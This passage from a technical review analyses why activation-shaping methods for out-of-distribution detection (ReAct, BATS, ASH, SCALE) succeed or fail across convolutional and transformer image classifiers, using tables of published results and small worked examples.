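For the unit in the example, λ = 1.25 gives an upper limit of 0.2 + 1.25 · 0.4 = 0.7. BATS lowers the typical OOD output from 1.8 to 0.7 and leaves the strong ID output of 0.6 unchanged. The lower limit is −0.3, which has no effect because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

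In practice, BATS is close to ReAct with a separate cap for each unit. If a unit's values are normally distributed, λ = 1.25 lowers the top 10.6% of them on ID data, close to the 10% that ReAct lowers with its usual 90th-percentile cap. Units that are typically more active get higher caps.

Zhu and colleagues explain the choice of λ as a trade-off between variance and bias. For normally distributed values, λ = 1.25 reduces the variance of BatchNorm's output by about 34%, which makes ID scores less scattered and the threshold easier to place. It lowers the average activation after the ReLU by only 0.05γ if the lower limit is below zero. The MobileNetV2 setting, λ = 0.4, reduces the variance by 87% but lowers the average by 0.23γ. A very small λ would remove differences that the classifier needs, as a very low cap does in ReAct.

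They compared the methods on the four original ImageNet test sets. Each cell gives average FPR95 and then average AUROC.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.16 / 85.82 | 32.22 / 92.95 | 27.11 / 94.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.85 / 87.10 | 35.45 / 91.88 | 29.54 / 93.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.00 / 85.46 | 46.70 / 88.05 | 41.09 / 90.39 |

BATS lowers FPR95 by five to six points more than ReAct does on all three networks. On the ResNet-50, most of that advantage comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls from 51.31% to 38.90%. On Places365, the two methods are almost equal.

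These figures are suitable for comparing methods but less suitable for comparing results across papers, because Zhu and colleagues ran all their ImageNet networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that is always slightly positive. The energy score's averages are close to those in the ReAct paper, but individual results differ. On iNaturalist, the energy score's FPR95 on the ResNet-50 is 46.65% with softplus and 55.72% in the ReAct paper.

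BATS also allows a rough check on where the harmful values arise, because a ResNet has BatchNorm in every block. Limiting the outputs of the first three stages together lowers FPR95 on the ResNet-50 only from 58.16% to 53.39%, whereas limiting the last stage alone lowers it to 27.11%. If mismatched statistics cause harm throughout the network, most of it either appears only in the last stage or can be corrected there. This check is weak because Zhu and colleagues set much looser limits in the early stages, with λ = 5 in the first two.

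The success of BATS doesn't conflict with the mismatch hypothesis. The frozen statistics describe ID images correctly even if they are wrong for OOD images, so a detector can use them to recognize unusual values. BATS's success also doesn't show that BatchNorm causes those values. Zhu and colleagues list the need for BatchNorm layers as a limitation and suggest that a set of training images could supply the typical ranges instead.

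A later method, LAPS, takes its ranges from training samples in this way. Kim and colleagues left BATS out of their comparison because it requires BatchNorm, but they could run LAPS on all ten of their networks. On the six layer-normalized networks, its AUROC was 0.3 to 9.1 points higher than ReAct's. Limits based on typical ranges therefore seem to work without BatchNorm, as long as the ranges can be obtained another way.

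### ReAct on networks without BatchNorm

If frozen statistics cause the peaks that ReAct removes, a network without those statistics should have few such peaks for ReAct to remove. Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on two such ImageNet networks. One used GroupNorm, which computes its statistics from each image. The other used weight normalization (WeightNorm), which learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately and never computes a mean or variance of the activations.

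Both networks still had the characteristic pattern of activations varying much more between units on OOD images than on ID images, and ReAct improved detection on both. The table gives the change from the energy score to ReAct, with FPR95 first and AUROC second.

| Test set | BatchNorm | WeightNorm | GroupNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | −35.3 / +6.3 | −21.0 / +3.4 | −25.9 / +4.5 |
| SUN | −35.1 / +8.3 | −16.7 / +3.8 | −13.5 / +2.4 |
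| Places365 | −31.1 / +8.7 | −8.6 / +1.1 | −12.7 / +3.0 |
| Textures | −6.4 / +3.8 | −47.9 / +16.3 | −6.7 / −1.5 |
| Average | −27.0 / +6.8 | −23.5 / +6.1 | −14.7 / +2.1 |

ReAct does not need BatchNorm to help. The WeightNorm result is the most direct evidence, since that network has no activation statistics that could be wrong. The result is also consistent with frozen BatchNorm processing an image just as an ordinary layer with suitable weights would. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly from these tests that a network adapted to ID data will respond abnormally to OOD data whichever normalization it uses.

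ReAct reduces average FPR95 almost as much with WeightNorm as with BatchNorm, but about half of WeightNorm's reduction comes from Textures alone. Over the other three sets, the average reduction is 33.8 points with BatchNorm, 15.4 with WeightNorm and 17.4 with GroupNorm. Part of the difference between BatchNorm and WeightNorm arises because the energy score already works better on the WeightNorm network, which leaves less room for improvement. But ReAct also removes a larger share of the false positives on these three sets with BatchNorm (56%) than with WeightNorm (33%) or GroupNorm (27%).

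So BatchNorm may well increase the benefit of ReAct without being the reason for it. But each column describes a single trained network, and differences in training could produce gaps of this size. ReAct's gain over the energy score was also larger on five of the six layer-normalized networks than on the ResNet-50, which counts against a simple rule that fresh statistics make the cap less useful.

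With the energy score alone, before any shaping, the BatchNorm network has an average AUROC of 86.17%, between 87.62% for WeightNorm and 85.38% for GroupNorm. The spread is small, and BatchNorm should have scored lowest if frozen statistics were a major source of detection errors.

### BatchNorm without a rectified output

EfficientNet allows the opposite test, because it has BatchNorm but no rectified output. MobileNetV2, which has both, is a good comparison because EfficientNet builds on its type of convolutional block. The table gives average AUROC over OpenOOD's five test sets. Kim and colleagues measured the values in the first two columns. Guglielmo and Masana measured those in the third, using a slightly smaller EfficientNet.

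| Detector | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B1 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.00 | 79.47 | – |
| Largest logit | 81.61 | 74.38 | – |
| Energy | 81.33 | 66.60 | 76.76 |
| ReAct | 83.36 | 77.71 | 84.27 |
| VRA | 84.01 | 78.33 | – |
| DICE | – | – | 43.32 |
| ASH-P | – | – | 63.24 |
| ASH-B | – | – | 47.50 |
| ASH-S | 85.47 | 47.94 | 56.18 |
| SCALE | 86.66 | 50.79 | 59.05 |

On MobileNetV2, the methods rank in the same order as on the ResNet-50, with SCALE first, ASH-S second and ReAct behind them. SCALE gains 5.3 points over the energy score. On EfficientNet-B1, SCALE loses 15.8 points and ASH-S loses 18.7, which leaves both close to chance. The losses on EfficientNet-B0 are about as large, even though the energy score is ten points higher there.

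BatchNorm is therefore not sufficient for ASH-S or SCALE to work. It is not sufficient for DICE either. On EfficientNet-B0, DICE has an AUROC of 43.32%, which is 33 points below the energy score and a much larger drop than on any of the layer-normalized networks that Guglielmo and Masana tested.

ReAct is again the exception, gaining 11.1 points over the energy score on EfficientNet-B1 and 7.5 on EfficientNet-B0. As on several layer-normalized networks, though, some of that gain only makes up for a poor energy score. On EfficientNet-B1, the energy score is 12.9 points worse than the MSP, so ReAct is still 1.8 points behind the MSP. A weak energy score is thus not specific to layer normalization either.

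EfficientNet behaves more like a ResNet under VRA, which does slightly better than ReAct on EfficientNet-B1 but much worse than ReAct on all six layer-normalized networks. This is probably because EfficientNet's negative activations are so small that VRA loses little by setting them to zero. ASH-S also fails less badly on EfficientNet, where it performs near chance, than on most layer-normalized networks, where it inverts the ranking.

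Comparing EfficientNet with MobileNetV2 doesn't completely isolate the effect of the activation function, because EfficientNet has extra layers that reweight its channels and the two families differ in depth and training. Training two EfficientNets in the same way, one with SiLU and one with ReLU, would show whether the sign of the activations is responsible.

### Normalization and rectification together

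The evidence can be arranged in a grid by normalization type (rows) and the sign of the penultimate activations (columns). "Gains" means a higher average AUROC than the energy score on ImageNet, and "loses" means a lower one.

| Normalization | Activations never negative | Activations can be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen statistics (BatchNorm) | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2: ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE gain | EfficientNet: ReAct gains, ASH-S and SCALE lose |
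| Statistics from each image (GroupNorm, LayerNorm) | GroupNorm network: ReAct gains, ASH and SCALE untested | ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and others: ReAct gains on five of six, ASH-S loses on all, SCALE varies |
| No activation statistics | WeightNorm network: ReAct gains; VGG-16: ASH gains | No tests |

The placement of the GroupNorm and WeightNorm networks assumes they were ResNets or similar networks ending in a ReLU. This is likely, because Sun and colleagues model all penultimate activations as non-negative.

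On VGG-16, ASH-B gained four points and ASH-S gained less than one. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network whose standard version has no normalization layers and passes the output of a ReLU to its last layer. If Djurisic and colleagues used the standard version rather than the BatchNorm variant, at least one form of ASH can work well without normalization. SCALE has no result for VGG-16.

The top row is the most informative for ASH-S and SCALE because both columns have BatchNorm, but the two methods work in one and fail in the other, so the normalization can't explain the difference. The right-hand column suggests the same, since ASH-S loses there whether the statistics are frozen or computed from each image. ReAct's gain doesn't vary consistently across rows or columns, and it changes more in size than in direction.

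The grid lacks a test of ASH-S and SCALE on a rectified network with GroupNorm. This could be done on networks such as BiT, a family of large ResNets that Google trained with GroupNorm, and normalizer-free ResNets could fill the gap for SCALE in the bottom row. If ASH-S and SCALE gained as much on these networks as on an ordinary ResNet-50, BatchNorm would no longer help explain their success. If they failed, negative activations could not fully explain the failures on transformers.

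## Why do negative activations break ASH and SCALE?

ASH-S and SCALE probably fail on EfficientNet mainly because some of its activations are negative. Negative values distort the ratio r and make ASH's pruning step remove information that the classifier needs. The distorted ratio can't be the whole explanation, because ASH-P doesn't use r and fails as badly as ASH-S.

### How cancellation distorts the ratio

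With non-negative activations, the ratio r = Q/Q_p is at least 1, and a high r means the total is spread over many units. Kim and colleagues point out that when activations can also be negative, positive and negative values can cancel, so neither Q nor Q_p measures magnitude.

LayerNorm subtracts each vector's own mean, so the positive and negative values cancel completely before its learned scale and shift. Computed on these values, Q is zero for every image, so r is zero and the multiplier exp(r) is 1. SCALE would then return the plain energy score, and ASH-S would match ASH-P. LayerNorm also divides by the standard deviation, but this scales Q and Q_p by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Swin's averaging over positions doesn't affect the result either, since an average of vectors that each sum to zero also sums to zero.

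The two ten-unit vectors from the earlier examples both have a mean of 1, so subtracting 1 from every unit centres them as LayerNorm would. Each row of the table keeps the two largest values, and the last two rows start from the centred vectors.

| Activations | ID total | ID top two | ID r | OOD total | OOD top two | OOD r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
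| Minus 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Minus 0.9 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Minus 1.1 | −1 | 2.8 | −0.36 | −1 | 5.8 | −0.17 |
| Minus 1, then ReLU | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Minus 1, then absolute values | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |

The third and fourth rows are closer to a real network, where the total is rarely exactly zero. The ID vector still has the higher ratio when the total is 1, but when the total is −1, the OOD vector has the higher ratio and gets the larger multiplier. Changing the offset by 0.2 reverses the order, even though the differences between the units are the same in both rows.

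In a real network, the offset comes from LayerNorm's learned parameters. Let x̂ⱼ be the normalized value of unit j, γⱼ its learned scale and βⱼ its learned shift. Because the x̂ⱼ sum to zero, the total can be written as

Q = Σⱼ βⱼ + Σⱼ (γⱼ − γ̄) · x̂ⱼ

where γ̄ is the average scale. The first sum is the same for every image. The second would vanish if all the scales were equal, and otherwise it depends on whether an image's most active units happen to have large scales. The total is therefore no longer zero, but it says little about how strongly the image activates the network.

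The measured ratios fit this derivation. On the ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues found clearly higher values of r for ID images than for OOD images. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, the two distributions overlapped, and r was sometimes higher for OOD images.

Negative values also stop the percentile from working as intended. Guglielmo and Masana note that r no longer rises steadily as the method prunes more. After subtracting 0.9 from each value in the ID vector, r is 1 if all ten values are kept, 0.22 if only the six positive ones are kept, and 0.48 if only the largest is kept. Once the cutoff is above zero, a lower percentile makes the denominator larger and moves r towards zero. On ViT-B/16, SwinV2-B, BEiTv2-B and EfficientNet-B1, where SCALE does clearly worse than the energy score, the tuning procedure of Kim and colleagues selected the 65th percentile, the lowest available, seemingly because it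 came closest to turning the multiplier off.

EfficientNet has no final LayerNorm to centre its activations, but its negative values, though small, can be numerous. Suppose that 100 of its 1,280 penultimate units average 1 and the other 1,180 average −0.08. The positive values sum to 100 and the negative ones to −94.4, so the total is only 5.6. A slight change in those 1,180 values could then double r or make it negative.

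### Why pruning fails even without the ratio

ASH-P computes no ratio, yet Guglielmo and Masana measured its AUROC at 22.32% on ViT-B/16 and 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B. On these networks, it deletes the most negative activations, which can be as informative as the most positive ones. A negative activation with a negative weight raises the class's logit, and setting the activation to zero removes that evidence.

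A small example shows how this can invert the ranking. A class has a weight of 1 on five units and −1 on five others. Both activation vectors sum to zero and have the same variance, so LayerNorm would divide them by the same number.

| Image | Units with weight 1 | Units with weight −1 | Logit, all units | Logit, two largest units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −1, −1, −2 | 10 | 3 |
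| OOD | 3, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 | 4 | 4 |

Half of the ID image's logit comes from negative activations with negative weights. Pruning removes these activations and two of the weaker positive ones, so the logit falls from 10 to 3. In the OOD image, pruning removes contributions of −1, −1, 1 and 1, which cancel, so the logit stays at 4. The OOD image therefore scores higher than the ID image after pruning.

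The example assumes that the signs of activations and weights agree more often on ID images. Kim and colleagues measured something close to this by splitting the predicted class's logit into terms that raise it and terms that lower it. On every network they plotted, the share of terms that lower it, weighted by size, tended to be smaller for ID images. In some pairs with matching signs, both the activation and the weight are negative, and ASH deletes these pairs. When ASH prunes at the 65th percentile, a vector with equally many positive and negative values loses all its negative values and the smallest 30% of its positive ones.

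The example is incomplete because it also relies on the OOD image's large peak. Kim and colleagues ran VRA on ViT-B/16 with activations below the median set to zero and those above the 80th percentile capped, which limits such peaks. The AUROC on iNaturalist was still only 17.86%. Large peaks may make the inversion worse, but removing the lower half of the activations can evidently cause one without them.

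A weak energy score doesn't explain the inversion either. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested ASH on a ViT-B/16 with different weights. The energy score and the MSP performed almost equally on this model, with AUROCs of 79.3% and 79.9%, but ASH reached 36.8%. *CORE* describes this as near chance, but it is well below 50%, so the ranking is partly inverted.

The separate effects of pruning and the ratio also explain how the three versions of ASH compare. If r is close to zero, ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by about 1 and should match ASH-P. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, the AUROCs of ASH-S and ASH-P are within a point of each other on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. They differ by ten points on ConvNeXt-B, so r probably varies more between images on that model.

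ASH-B sets each of its n survivors to Q/n. If Q is zero, every image gets the same score and the AUROC is 50%, close to the 52.57% measured on ViT-B/16. If Q is negative, ASH-B turns the strongest positive activations into negative ones. This explanation assumes that Guglielmo and Masana ran the original formula. Their summary of the method instead sets each survivor to the survivors' average, which would stay positive and would probably produce an inversion like ASH-P's.

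### Flat or heavy-tailed activations

Researchers describe transformer activations in two ways. Yang and colleagues write that ASH assumes the sparse activations of ReLU networks, whereas transformer features are "uniformly distributed due to LayerNorm". Kim and colleagues instead find heavy tails on both sides of zero, meaning that extreme positive and negative values are both fairly common. They report heavier tails for OOD images than for ID images.

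Taken literally, the first description can't follow from LayerNorm, which fixes the mean and variance of a vector's values but not the shape of their distribution. For example, a vector with five values of 1 and five of −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does a vector with one value of 3 and nine of −1/3. LayerNorm would leave both unchanged before its learned scale and shift, although only the second is dominated by an outlier.

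The difference matters because a ratio of absolute values depends only on the shape of their distribution. With a cutoff at the 85th percentile, the ratio would be 3.60 for a uniform distribution, 2.82 for a normal distribution and 2.30 for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. If ID and OOD activations were both uniform, every image would have nearly the same ratio, making it useless for detection. If OOD activations have heavier tails than ID activations, their ratio is lower, as SCALE requires.

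The second description has better support. Kim and colleagues plotted the values within each image's vector, which are the values the ratio uses. Guglielmo and Masana sorted the activations of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B and found that OOD images differed strongly from the ID average at both the high and low ends, in opposite directions, which is consistent with heavier tails on both sides. The CORE paper plots a ViT's activations by unit, and the caption describes them as symmetric with no clear separation between ID and OOD. A plot by unit can easily fail to show heavy tails if different images peak at different units.

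Yang and colleagues may have meant only that transformer activations are dense, with few values at or near zero. Dense activations can still have heavy tails. This reading also agrees with the explanation for ASH's failure, since deleting two thirds of a dense vector removes much more than deleting two thirds of a sparse one.

### Repairing the ratio

If cancellation causes SCALE's failure, removing the signs before computing the ratio should restore its performance. There are two simple ways to do this. One is to apply a ReLU, as a method called LTS does before it scales the logits. The other is to use absolute values throughout, as Kim and colleagues propose:

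r_abs = Σᵢ |hᵢ| / (sum of the |hᵢ| above their own p-th percentile)

Both repairs use the ReLU or the absolute value only to compute the multiplier. SCALE still multiplies the original activations, including the negative ones, so the classifier loses no information. Both versions of the ratio are at least 1, and on a ResNet both equal the original r.

In the ten-unit example, both repairs give the ID vector the higher ratio again. Absolute values restore most of the original gap, giving 8/3 for the ID vector and 12/6 for the OOD vector, while the ReLU version gives 4/3 and 6/6. The ReLU version also fails when an image has no more positive activations than the percentile would keep, because the numerator and denominator then contain the same values and r is exactly 1. This happens with the OOD vector, which has only two positive values after centring.

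Kim and colleagues compared the versions on the seven networks in their study that have negative activations. The table gives average AUROC over OpenOOD's five test sets. The last two columns show how many percentage points SCALE with absolute values scores above or below the largest logit and the MSP.

| Network | SCALE | With ReLU | With absolute values | From largest logit | From MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
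| ResNet-50 (reference) | 90.24 | 90.24 | 90.24 | +6.24 | +9.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 | +4.51 | +0.97 |
| Swin-B | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 | +5.36 | −1.82 |
| SwinV2-B | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 | +2.93 | −0.70 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 | +7.65 | +1.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 | −1.00 | −2.52 |
| BEiTv2-B | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 | −0.34 | −2.64 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 | +6.51 | +1.42 |

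Computing SCALE's multiplier from absolute values raises its AUROC by 13 to 30 points on six of the seven networks. Nothing else in the method changes, so this is strong evidence that cancellation caused most of SCALE's collapse. With this change, SCALE also beats the energy score on every network, whereas the ReLU version does not beat it on BEiTv2-B.

The ReLU version recovers most of the gain on the two Swins, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, but much less on EfficientNet-B1, where it is 13.6 points behind absolute values and barely above the energy score's 66.60%. This is surprising, because EfficientNet's negative activations are the smallest of all. One possible reason is that most of its units are slightly negative on a typical image. The ReLU ratio would then be 1 or close to it for many images and would hardly distinguish between them, whereas absolute values also count the many weak units.

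The repair also doesn't depend on symmetric tails. Kim and colleagues introduced absolute values because activations in layer-normalized networks have symmetric tails, but their largest gain was on EfficientNet-B1, whose activations have a long tail only on the positive side.

### What the repaired ratio doesn't restore

Repaired SCALE performs much better than the original but hardly better than the MSP, the simplest baseline. It beats the MSP by at most 1.4 points and does worse on four of the seven networks, whereas the original beats the MSP by 9.0 points on the ResNet-50. Its FPR95 is lower than the MSP's on four of the seven networks, but by at most 5.5 points, compared with almost 30 points for the original on the ResNet-50.

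Part of the shortfall comes from near-OOD images. On SSB-Hard, repaired SCALE's AUROC is 3.1 to 8.1 points below the MSP's on all seven networks, while on the ResNet-50 SCALE is 5.1 points ahead. On iNaturalist, repaired SCALE beats the MSP on five of the seven, but by at most 4.3 points, compared with SCALE's 9.6-point lead on the ResNet-50.

A large constant multiplier would rank images by their largest logit, so any AUROC above the largest logit's must come from variation in the ratio across images. This variation adds 6.2 points on the ResNet-50, slightly more on ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B1, and slightly less on Swin-B and ViT-B/16. The ratio therefore works about as well on these four networks as on the ResNet-50.

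The difference comes from the score that the repaired ratio multiplies, the largest logit. This score beats the MSP by 2.8 points on the ResNet-50 but trails it by 1.5 to 7.2 points on the seven other networks. On ConvNeXt-B, for example, the repaired ratio adds 7.7 points to a score that starts 6.5 points behind the MSP. Negative activations explain why the original ratio made detection worse, but they don't directly explain why the largest logit is a weaker score on these networks.

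### DeiT3 and BEiTv2

On DeiT3-B, the repair leaves average AUROC unchanged at 80.49%, but the effect varies by dataset. AUROC rises by 2.8 points on SSB-Hard, 1.6 on iNaturalist and 0.6 on NINCO, and falls by 3.5 on Textures and 1.5 on OpenImage-O. FPR95 improves from 65.09% to 62.53%.

Kim and colleagues found that using absolute values made the ratio worse at separating ID from OOD images on DeiT3-B but better on the other networks. They attribute this to the tails of DeiT3-B's activation distribution, where the density fluctuates instead of declining smoothly, which could make the sum above the cutoff unreliable. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why DeiT3-B's tails are different. As with DeiT3-B's other unusual results, its training is a more likely cause than LayerNorm itself.

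On BEiTv2-B, taking absolute values seems to help only by removing a harmful multiplier, without adding a useful one. The repair raises the AUROC by 14.3 points over the original SCALE, but leaves it 0.3 points below that of the largest logit, and the repaired ratios of ID and OOD images nearly coincide. Kim and colleagues report the same kind of improvement for BEiTv2-B and ViT-B/16, but the ratio adds information only on ViT-B/16.

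### Does LayerNorm also discard the feature norm?

LayerNorm might also explain why the largest logit is a weak score. A vector's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm gives every vector with D entries a norm of almost exactly √D, which is about 27.7 for ViT-B/16's 768 units. If unfamiliar images produce weaker features overall, a ResNet passes that difference on to its logits, but a ViT's final LayerNorm removes most of it, and no multiplier computed from the normalized vector can restore it.

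EfficientNet-B1 suggests that this is not the full explanation. It has no final LayerNorm, so differences in norm can reach the last layer, yet its largest logit trails the MSP by 5.1 points and repaired SCALE leads the MSP by only 1.4. On MobileNetV2, which has a similar architecture but rectified activations, SCALE leads by 7.7 points.

The two Swins offer a weaker check because they average over image positions after LayerNorm. Their features still vary in norm, since the average of several vectors is longer when the vectors point in similar directions. Even so, repaired SCALE is slightly worse than the MSP on both Swins and slightly better on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B. But the norm of a Swin's features measures agreement between positions rather than overall strength, so it may not replace the lost information.

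Guglielmo and Masana provide some indirect evidence from a different kind of detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training data. Dividing each feature vector by its norm removes all information about its length. The table gives average FPR95 before and after this division, for both the standard distance and a relative version that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

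| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 52.0 | 38.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 48.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 70.4 | 39.3 |

Removing the norm makes both detectors worse on the ResNet-50 and better on the Swin. One would expect this if the norm carries useful information in a ResNet but is mostly noise after a Swin's LayerNorm and pooling. But the pattern isn't consistent across ResNets, since on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removing the norm improves the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and slightly worsens the relative one. These detectors also use distances rather than logits, so the results may not carry over to the energy score.

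A more direct test would record the mean and standard deviation that the final LayerNorm computes for each image and check whether they separate ID from OOD images. If they do, adding them back to the score should close part of the gap to the ResNet-50. Otherwise, the weakness of the largest logit must have another cause, most likely training.

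## Why do results also vary among convolutional networks with ReLU?

A network with batch normalization and a final ReLU has no negative activations, so SCALE's ratio r is always at least 1. Activation shaping can still make detection worse on such a network, sometimes by as much as on EfficientNet, and negative activations can't be the cause.

### Losses on RegNet, DenseNet and CIFAR-10

Regmi tested five ImageNet networks that combine BatchNorm with a rectified output. Two are standard ResNets, and ResNeXt-50 is a ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. DenseNet-201 feeds each layer the outputs of earlier layers in its block, and RegNet-Y-16 comes from a systematic search over ResNet-like designs. Each cell gives AUROC on near-OOD images first, then on far-OOD images.

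| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.52 / 88.09 | 68.81 / 92.98 | 71.33 / 94.43 | 74.20 / 95.39 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.54 / 88.23 | 75.00 / 93.10 | 76.61 / 94.06 | 78.60 / 95.05 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 71.61 / 87.86 | 74.13 / 92.69 | 75.25 / 93.47 | 76.20 / 93.54 |
| DenseNet-201 | 68.68 / 87.15 | 73.65 / 92.65 | 52.30 / 92.17 | 73.72 / 92.70 |
| RegNet-Y-16 | 84.76 / 93.82 | 75.37 / 86.17 | 67.81 / 83.94 | 82.90 / 94.16 |

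All three methods help on the two ResNets and ResNeXt-50. On RegNet-Y-16, ReAct and ASH lose between 8 and 17 points, while SCALE gains 0.3 on far-OOD images and loses 1.9 on near-OOD images. The energy score is already very good on this network, which could explain a small gain but not a large loss. BFAct, which generalizes ReAct's clipping, does even worse than ReAct, with 66.09% and 77.22%, so clipping seems to remove useful information on this network.

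The DenseNet-201 result is harder to explain. ASH raises far-OOD AUROC by 5.0 points but lowers near-OOD AUROC by 16.4, while ReAct and SCALE raise both by about five points. Regmi probably ran ASH-B, which gives all surviving units the same value. Near-OOD images activate many of the same units as training images, so a detector may need differences in activation strength to tell the two apart. But ASH also discards those differences on the ResNet-50, where it improves near-OOD detection, so losing them is at best part of the explanation.

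There are also losses on CIFAR-10. Guglielmo and Masana tested the methods in OpenOOD's four main set-ups, three of which use a ResNet-18. The table gives average AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 |
| DICE | 82.27 | 79.80 | 87.19 | 83.80 |
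| ASH-P | 89.47 | 80.34 | 88.02 | 85.44 |
| ASH-B | 77.50 | 79.79 | 89.24 | 88.75 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 |

On CIFAR-10, none of the methods beats the energy score. SCALE does worse than energy on all six OOD datasets, by 2.8 points on Places365 and 6.9 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). DICE does only 1.8 points worse than energy on SVHN, but 14.6 points worse on Places365.

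These losses are unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three separately trained networks, and SCALE's average loss of 4.8 points is well above the standard deviation between them, which is about 1.8 points for SCALE and 1.0 for the energy score. Kim and colleagues found the same ranking on a single ResNet-18, with 89.64% for the energy score, 86.21% for SCALE and 85.23% for ASH-S.

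CIFAR-10 doesn't fully explain the variation either. In the original papers, DICE and ASH-S both improved detection on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, although the OOD images differed from OpenOOD's. Regmi used the same six OOD datasets as OpenOOD and averaged the results of a DenseNet-101 and a wide ResNet. In those averages, SCALE was within 0.2 points of the energy score on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, so its worse performance on the ResNet-18 depends at least partly on the network.

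### What the sorted activations look like

Results may vary because the shape of the activation vectors differs between networks. Guglielmo and Masana compared these shapes by sorting each image's activations and averaging them at each rank over a dataset. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images have the high peaks that ReAct is designed to clip, but on the three ResNet-18 networks the pattern is reversed. On the CIFAR-10 network, OOD images have flatter profiles than ID images, with weaker top activations and stronger low-ranked ones.

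Two invented ten-unit vectors show why the reversed pattern matters. The ID vector is (4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the flatter OOD vector is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). As before, if a class's weights are all 1, its logit is the sum of the vector's entries.

| Treatment | ID sum | OOD sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| ReAct, cap at 2 | 8 | 8 |
| ASH-P, two largest kept | 6 | 3 |
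| ASH-S, two largest kept | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| SCALE, same cutoff | 52.9 | 115.1 |

The cap lowers only the ID vector and removes its advantage. SCALE does more harm because it gives the OOD vector a multiplier almost three times as large, since r is 8/3 = 2.67 for the OOD vector and 10/6 = 1.67 for the ID vector. Pruning alone keeps the correct order and widens the gap.

The two reports of FPR95 on CIFAR-10 suggest that SCALE's multiplier does this to some real images. Kim and colleagues measured an increase from 40.38% with the energy score to 44.13% with SCALE, while Guglielmo and Masana report a much larger one, from 48.24% to 71.77%. Guglielmo and Masana probably count OOD images as positive. If so, the highest-scoring 5% of OOD images outscore about 72% of ID images under SCALE, compared with 48% under the energy score. Most of the increase would then come from a small group of OOD images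 with very high scores, and an exponential multiplier can easily produce such scores.

ReAct's results also fit the profiles. It raises AUROC by 3.1 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where OOD images have higher peaks than in-distribution images, and changes it by less than a point on the three ResNet-18 set-ups, where they don't.

Lowering high activations can still help when its premise is false. On CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana lowered only activations above the ID average for their rank. The average energy score fell from 9.09 to 8.47 for ID images and only from 5.96 to 5.87 for OOD images, so the two averages moved closer together. AUROC nevertheless rose by 1.53 points because the scores became less spread out. Their standard deviation fell from 1.51 to 1.05 for ID images and from 1.69 to 1.42 for OOD images. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the averages grew from about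 1.95 to 2.08. ReAct's derivation compares only average reductions, so it doesn't account for this change in spread.

### Does SCALE's condition predict which method works?

According to Xu and colleagues' theorem, scaling helps and pruning hurts if μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition held in only one of the four set-ups.

That one is very probably ImageNet with the ResNet-50. A flatter vector has a higher mean relative to its spread. In the ten-unit example, μ/σ is 0.85 for the ID vector and 1.57 for the flatter OOD vector, so the condition fails. Of the four networks, only the ResNet-50 gives OOD images the more peaked profile, and Kim and colleagues also found higher values of r for ID images on a ResNet-50.

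Guglielmo and Masana also compared how much of the total activation comes from activations above each percentile. Where the condition fails, that share is smaller for OOD images at most percentiles. They conclude from the theorem that pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles in three of the four set-ups. Their detection results allow a more direct check. The table below gives differences in AUROC. Pruning alone is ASH-P minus the energy score, scaling alone is SCALE minus the energy score, and the last column is ASH-S minus SCALE.

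| Set-up | Pruning alone | Scaling alone | Adding pruning to scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.53 | −4.82 | −2.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.19 | +1.14 | +0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.51 | +2.78 | +0.22 |
| ImageNet | +1.41 | +6.39 | −0.74 |

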